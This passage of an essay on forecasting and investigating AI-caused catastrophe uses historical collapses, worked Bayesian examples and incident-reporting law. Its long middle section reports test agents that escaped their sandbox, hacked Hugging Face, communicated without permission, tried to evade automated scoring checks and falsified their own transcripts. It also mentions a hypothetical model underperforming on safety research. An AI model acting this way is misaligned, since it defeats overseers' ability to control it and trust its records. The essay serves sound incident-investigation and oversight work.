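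The time limit was "the next decade or two". At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the answer is about 10 per cent for one decade and 18 per cent for two. It is also unclear whether a collapse counts if some governments survive or if order returns after a month. Extinction had its own question, so some respondents may have included it here and others left it out. Voters thought existential risks were more likely than experts did, but the wording was vague enough that the two groups may have been imagining different events. The slider also moved in steps of 1 per cent, so respondents could not answer "one in a thousand".

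A better version might read:

> These questions are about countries that together held at least half of the world's people in 2026. What is the chance, from any cause, that for at least two years, beginning before 1 January 2037, households in those countries will receive less than half as much electricity as in 2026 and no national government there will collect taxes across most of its territory? If this happens, what is the chance that it would not have happened without AI?

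The question covers a group of countries large enough for their failure to be a global event, but small enough that people elsewhere could record it. Household electricity is a proxy for a complex society because supplying it takes fuel, engineers, spare parts and a way to pay for them. Total electricity would be a bad proxy because data centres might keep running while homes had no power. The number of public employees would be worse, because a government that replaced its clerks with AI could appear to have collapsed. The condition about taxes excludes a country where an enemy has bombed the grid but the government still works. These measures would not detect disempowerment, which needs a question about a different function, such as whether voters can still remove a government.

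Asking about AI separately is useful because people who agree that the world is fragile may still disagree about whether AI would cause a collapse.

The next step is to estimate vulnerability and trigger separately, as historians do with the Hittites. The vulnerability might be that power companies serving half the world's people could no longer run their grids for a week without AI. The trigger might be an AI failure or an AI-assisted attack that cuts off 500 million people for a week. If V is the vulnerability, T the trigger and C the collapse, and if V and T are independent, the risk by this route is

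P(T) × [P(V) × P(C given T and V) + P(not V) × P(C given T without V)].

Suppose, using invented figures, that the trigger has a 20 per cent chance of occurring and the vulnerability a 40 per cent chance of being present. If the trigger occurs, the chance of collapse is 5 per cent with the vulnerability and 0.5 per cent without it. The chance that the trigger occurs and collapse follows is then 0.46 per cent, which a slider marked in whole percentage points would record as 0 or 1. If companies kept enough manual controls to halve the chance of vulnerability, the result would fall to 0.28 per cent. Estimating each chance separately shows where effort would help and lets a forecaster revise one estimate without redoing the others.

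Forecasters also need to define warning signs in advance, because the researchers who studied the Pueblo timbers already knew when construction had stopped. A forecaster could decide now to raise the estimate of vulnerability if more than a fifth of power companies fail a yearly drill in operating without AI, and to lower it if fewer than a twentieth do. The thresholds are debatable, but they should be published before the drills so that nobody can decide afterwards that they had expected a bad result all along, or that it did not count.

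Forecasters should also record every alarm, including those that came to nothing, with its date, its probability and what people did about it. If an alarm led a company to repair its controls and the repair prevented the harm, the alarm may look false afterward. Without a record of the repair, someone like Mueller would count the alarm as a failure, and the forecaster would be tempted to claim every quiet year as a success.

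Past societies can supply evidence for one part of a forecast of AI catastrophe, the chance that a society collapses after a severe shock. Researchers could collect many shocks like the earthquakes at Antioch and the droughts in Anatolia, choosing them by size rather than outcome, and count how often the state survived. They would have to estimate the chance that AI causes such a shock from drills, security tests and records of AI failures, because no earlier society relied on AI.

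## How could anyone establish what caused an AI catastrophe?

Survivors of an AI catastrophe would need to know what caused it, because the wrong explanation could lead them to ban a harmless system or rebuild the one responsible. They would probably have far better records than archaeologists do. But hindsight could bias their judgment, and many of the records would belong to companies and officials with something to lose.

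The disputes over past collapses suggest how to proceed:

1. Say what failed. "The Maya collapse" was really many collapses.
2. Work out the order of events before choosing a cause. At Tell Tweini, decades may have separated the drought from the fire.
3. List rival explanations, including one in which AI played no part. Heavy taxes seem to explain Rome's empty fields well until someone adds plague to the list.
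4. Write down the traces that each explanation would leave, and only then look for them. Researchers could test the ecocide thesis because it predicted a population crash of a certain size in a certain century.
5. Check that the evidence could tell the explanations apart. A burned palace looks much the same whether raiders or an earthquake started the fire, and a test with low statistical power can miss a real effect.
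6. Compare the case with places that had the same shock and survived. Chichén Itzá seems to have outlasted the droughts that helped to end Uxmal.
7. Separate the trigger, the vulnerability and the failed response. In the 1590s, Ottoman peasants suffered from their government's demands as well as from drought.

The early steps matter because people who have already picked a cause find it easy to fit the dates and traces to it.

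### A blackout that brings down a government

Suppose a power cut spreads across a country of ten million people one July, and card payments stop the same day. The government can't pay its police. Two weeks later, crowds occupy the ministries and the cabinet flees. After a year, a new government appoints a commission to find out why.

The commission first dates the failures of the grid, the payment system and the government separately. The power failed at 2.10 in the afternoon. Card payments failed six hours later, when the batteries at the main payment centre ran out. Police officers began to stay at home on the sixth day, and the government fell on the fifteenth. This chronology is evidence against a popular theory that hackers struck the grid and the banks at the same moment.

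The commission considers three explanations for the power cut. An AI agent that the grid company used to balance supply and demand may have misread the situation and disconnected working lines. Attackers may have taken over the agent's account and given the same orders. Or a heatwave may have overloaded old lines, in which case AI had nothing to do with it.

To weigh them, the commission uses Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each explanation, then multiplies it by the chance of finding each piece of evidence if that explanation were true. Dividing each result by the total of all three makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

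P(cause given evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence given cause) / total for all causes.

All the figures here are invented. Heat starts well ahead because most past blackouts in this country had ordinary causes.

| | Agent's error | Attack | Heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the evidence | 20 per cent | 10 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Chance that switches would record orders to disconnect lines that had not overheated | 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 5 per cent |
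| Chance that the agent's log for that hour would be missing | 30 per cent | 60 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Chance that a neighbouring country with the same heat, but no such agent, would keep its power | 80 per cent | 60 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Probability after the evidence | 55 per cent | 41 per cent | 4 per cent |

The agent's error comes to 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0384, the attack to 0.0288 and the heat to 0.00315. The total is 0.07035, and the agent's error accounts for 55 per cent of it.

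The switches' records all but eliminate the heatwave, but they can't separate an agent that made a mistake from an attacker who used its account. The missing log is weaker evidence of an attack than it would seem in a newspaper. It only doubles the odds of an attack relative to an error, because logs also disappear when the power goes off. The evidence as a whole slightly favours an attack, and the agent's error remains more probable only because it started with twice the probability. A second commission that began with 10 per cent for the error and 20 for the attack would end with 24 and 72 per cent, so two honest groups could blame different culprits on the same evidence.

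The two commissions need evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. A telephone company might have a record of someone logging in to the agent's account from abroad just before the power cut. Suppose the chance of finding such a record is 70 per cent if there was an attack and 5 per cent otherwise. Finding it would raise the probability of an attack to 91 per cent for the first commission and 97 per cent for the second, so they would nearly agree. But if the company deletes these records after 90 days, the record would have been gone for nine months by the time either commission arrived.

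The arithmetic has two other weaknesses. Multiplying the chances assumes that, once we know the cause, one piece of evidence doesn't make another more or less likely. The percentages also assume that one of the three explanations is right. The cause could be something not on the list, such as a dismissed engineer who still had a password, so the commission should keep some probability for causes it hasn't thought of.

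The cause of the power cut does not explain why the government fell, so the commission compares the provinces. One province paid its police in cash kept at local offices, and it stayed calm throughout. This suggests that the country was vulnerable because wages depended on a payment system with six hours of battery power. But one province is weak evidence, since its governor may simply have been popular, so the commission should look for other provinces that could still pay their police.

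The response failed too, because ministers argued for four days about who could authorise emergency cash. Even if attackers caused the power cut, AI might have added to the vulnerability. If the grid company had replaced the staff who could restart the lines by hand with AI, the blackout would have lasted longer. The answer to "Did AI cause the collapse?" would then be different for the trigger and for the vulnerability.

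### What did the agents at OpenAI want?

An inquiry in 2026 followed several of these steps for a much smaller event. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the programmer Willison, Hugging Face still did not know which AI model was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

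Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. They had records unlike anything available to historians of the Hittites: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

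METR concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored. Early coverage in The Decoder gave the more obvious explanation, that they wanted to steal the answers. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden code by exploiting a particular weakness in a program, which was impossible for many of them. They had soon found another way to work out the code, but they believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them.

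METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scoring system, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Many had several motives. The main motive for about 60 per cent was to understand the scoring, and for about 30 per cent it was to get solutions or other agents' attempts. The agents were mistaken about the danger, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how they had got the code.

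An investigator with only Hugging Face's records would have seen agents searching through test data, and could reasonably have concluded that they were after the answers. But another motive would have left much the same traces on the server. The agents' chains of thought helped to separate the two motives, although METR still found them hard to distinguish in some agents. An AI system did the classification, and nobody had time to check it carefully. Even a correct reading of the chains of thought wouldn't prove the motives, because a model's stated reasons are only evidence of them.

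The findings improved a great deal as METR received more records. For the first two visits, it had at most about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was selection on the outcome, since agents that had used the board for other things were likely to be missing. OpenAI later estimated that those transcripts accounted for only about 30 per cent of the messages about the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the transcripts of agents that had used the main board for any purpose. METR then drew 100 messages at random and matched 99 of them to agents in the transcripts.

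This test of completeness is the best part of the inquiry. Like the simulations of a population crash on Easter Island, it checked whether the method could have detected what it was meant to detect. The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but even the full set METR studied covered only the 1,200 or so that used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR could therefore say little about why other agents facing the same test had stayed out of it.

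OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides part of that comparison. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This is good evidence that unsolved tasks contributed, but it is less clear how. Agents may have turned to the board because they were stuck, or agents with easier tasks may have finished before they had time to find it.

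### OpenAI's explanation and California's

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes it to four patterns in the models' behaviour. The agents cheated to raise their scores, persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant these findings were. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

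California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames OpenAI's decisions for the Hugging Face hack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He also claims that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, because its culture put growth ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

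These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly cover different parts of the event. METR describes what triggered the agents' behavior. OpenAI uses its four patterns to describe a weakness in its models, and California describes a weakness in how the company tested them. The ignored signs are part of the failed response. Each party also has a reason for its emphasis. A lawsuit depends on showing that the defendant made bad choices, while OpenAI looks better if the trouble comes from models that misbehave everywhere.

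OpenAI's own findings support part of California's case. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR was not asked to assess the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test, but thought they would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. The attack would therefore probably have been much smaller with the usual safeguards. OpenAI was not necessarily reckless to reduce them, since it had a legitimate reason to learn what its models could do, but reducing them made secure isolation more important.

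*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". This is the hardest claim to judge, because everyone now knows which warnings mattered. According to the suit, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If most of those cases came before July, the company had ample reason to expect another. But a court would also need to know how many ended harmlessly, because that affects how alarming one more would have looked in May.

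None of this fully explains why training produced models that behaved this way. METR had agreed not to investigate that question, and it could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together. This is plausible, and OpenAI found that such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. But it would also have become more common if agents had simply got better at finding ways to communicate. Training a similar model without teamwork would be a better test.

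AI investigators can repeat an event with one thing changed, whereas historians cannot rerun the thirteenth century BC without the drought. Suppose a developer gives a model two matched sets of coding tasks and finds that it does worse when the work is described as safety research. Because the tasks match, the description probably causes the difference. But the experiment would not show what in the model's training made it respond that way, and the developer might not find out even with full access to the model.

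### Missing, private and falsified records

Repairs and crashes can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected software in early July, before the attack, it erased an earlier message board as a side effect. Some transcripts lost material when an agent's virtual machine crashed and restarted from an earlier state. METR estimates that it had records of slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against the exact times of 20 actions, much as archaeologists calibrate radiocarbon dates against tree rings.

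The Hittites' records ended as their government failed. An AI catastrophe could likewise destroy the records of its last weeks, because modern logs depend on electricity, working storage and a company that can still pay for both. Investigators would then have a detailed account of the slow build-up but almost nothing about the trigger, and would be tempted to overrate the build-up's role.

Most of the surviving records would belong to companies with an interest in what investigators conclude. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used message boards since May and went on to break into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important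 to METR's conclusions. It admits that its concern not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected how it drafted and edited its account. METR stands by its findings, but readers can't check them against the unpublished records.

Legal power does not guarantee access either. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve everything related to the intrusion, but the first message board had disappeared a month earlier. Alabama later issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California had issued its own, and says in its lawsuit that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted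 messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. If California is right, a government that could compel answers saw far less than OpenAI's invited guests, who saw more than a thousand full transcripts.

A further problem is that AI systems can falsify the records they write. At least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, and they seemed intended to fool the automated scoring rather than people. More skilful forgeries would have been harder to find. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had also gained control of some of its systems, so METR could not rule out that they had altered messages, though it thought this unlikely.

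METR also relied on AI to read the records, because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. Its AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deception. METR did not catch an analyst lying but was not confident that it would have. Historians face a similar problem when they rely on palace scribes for evidence about the palace.

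Investigators could reduce the risk by using models from several companies and testing each one first. They could plant 50 examples of deception in the transcripts and count how many the model reports. If it finds 40, it misses one in five. If the transcripts also contained three real cases, the chance that it would miss all three would be 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. This assumes that the real cases are no harder to spot than the planted ones and that the model's mistakes are independent. A model inclined to conceal a certain kind of deception would break both assumptions, so the planted examples should include many kinds.

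### When nothing breaks on a particular day

Gradual disempowerment would be harder to investigate than a blackout, because people might not lose their influence on any single date. A society could hand its decisions to AI one office at a time, much as Norse Greenland may have emptied a few families at a time.

People left the Mesa Verde region in order from the driest land to the wettest, which helped to show that drought had driven them out. Investigators could compare places that adopted AI at different times. Suppose three regions let AI decide welfare claims from 2028, 2031 and 2034, and in each region the share of appeals won by citizens begins to fall within two years. A national recession would probably have affected all three at once. If each fall were equally likely to begin in any of twelve years, the chance that all three would begin within two years of their own region's change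 by luck is (2/12)³, or about 0.5 per cent.

A region might have turned to AI because its welfare office was already failing. To check this, investigators would need several years of figures from before the change, which nobody can collect afterwards. They would also need to know who was really making the decisions. An official may sign every decision but approve whatever the AI recommends, and the archive would still show the official in charge. It would be more useful to record how often officials overrule the system and whether they notice a plainly wrong recommendation inserted as a test.

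### What companies have to report and keep

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

The Act also has more detailed rules for AI in "high-risk" uses, such as running power grids and other critical infrastructure. These systems must log events automatically, and companies must keep the logs for at least six months. Companies must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. That last rule is especially valuable, given what OpenAI's repairs erased. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed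 postponing the high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for uses like these. Logs kept for only six months would also be gone before the invented commission started work, after a year.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If developers remove sensitive material from the safety documents they must publish, they have to keep the full versions for five years.

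The law's definitions are narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody has reported either in the Hugging Face case. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the July agents met that test, since they often tried to evade automated checks but seldom seemed to try to fool people. The law also defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident, so it would not cover a slow loss of influence.

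Explaining an incident is also much harder than reporting it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Carson Ezell and two colleagues considered what an explanation would require. An incident can result from how developers built the system, from the circumstances in which it was working (such as a malicious instruction on a web page), or from an error in the agent's reasoning. They argue that to tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documents about the system, access to the system, and information about the tools it used. They also point out that most incident reports rely on public information, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought. METR had the logs but could not run the main model, which is one reason it could say much more about the agents' goals than about how those goals arose.

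The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. The logs also need protection, because in July agents gained control of some of the systems OpenAI was running them on. Copies that only the developer holds may therefore not be safe from the agents they describe. A company could send its logs every day to an outside body, which would date and seal them, store them offline in another country, and open them only after an incident.
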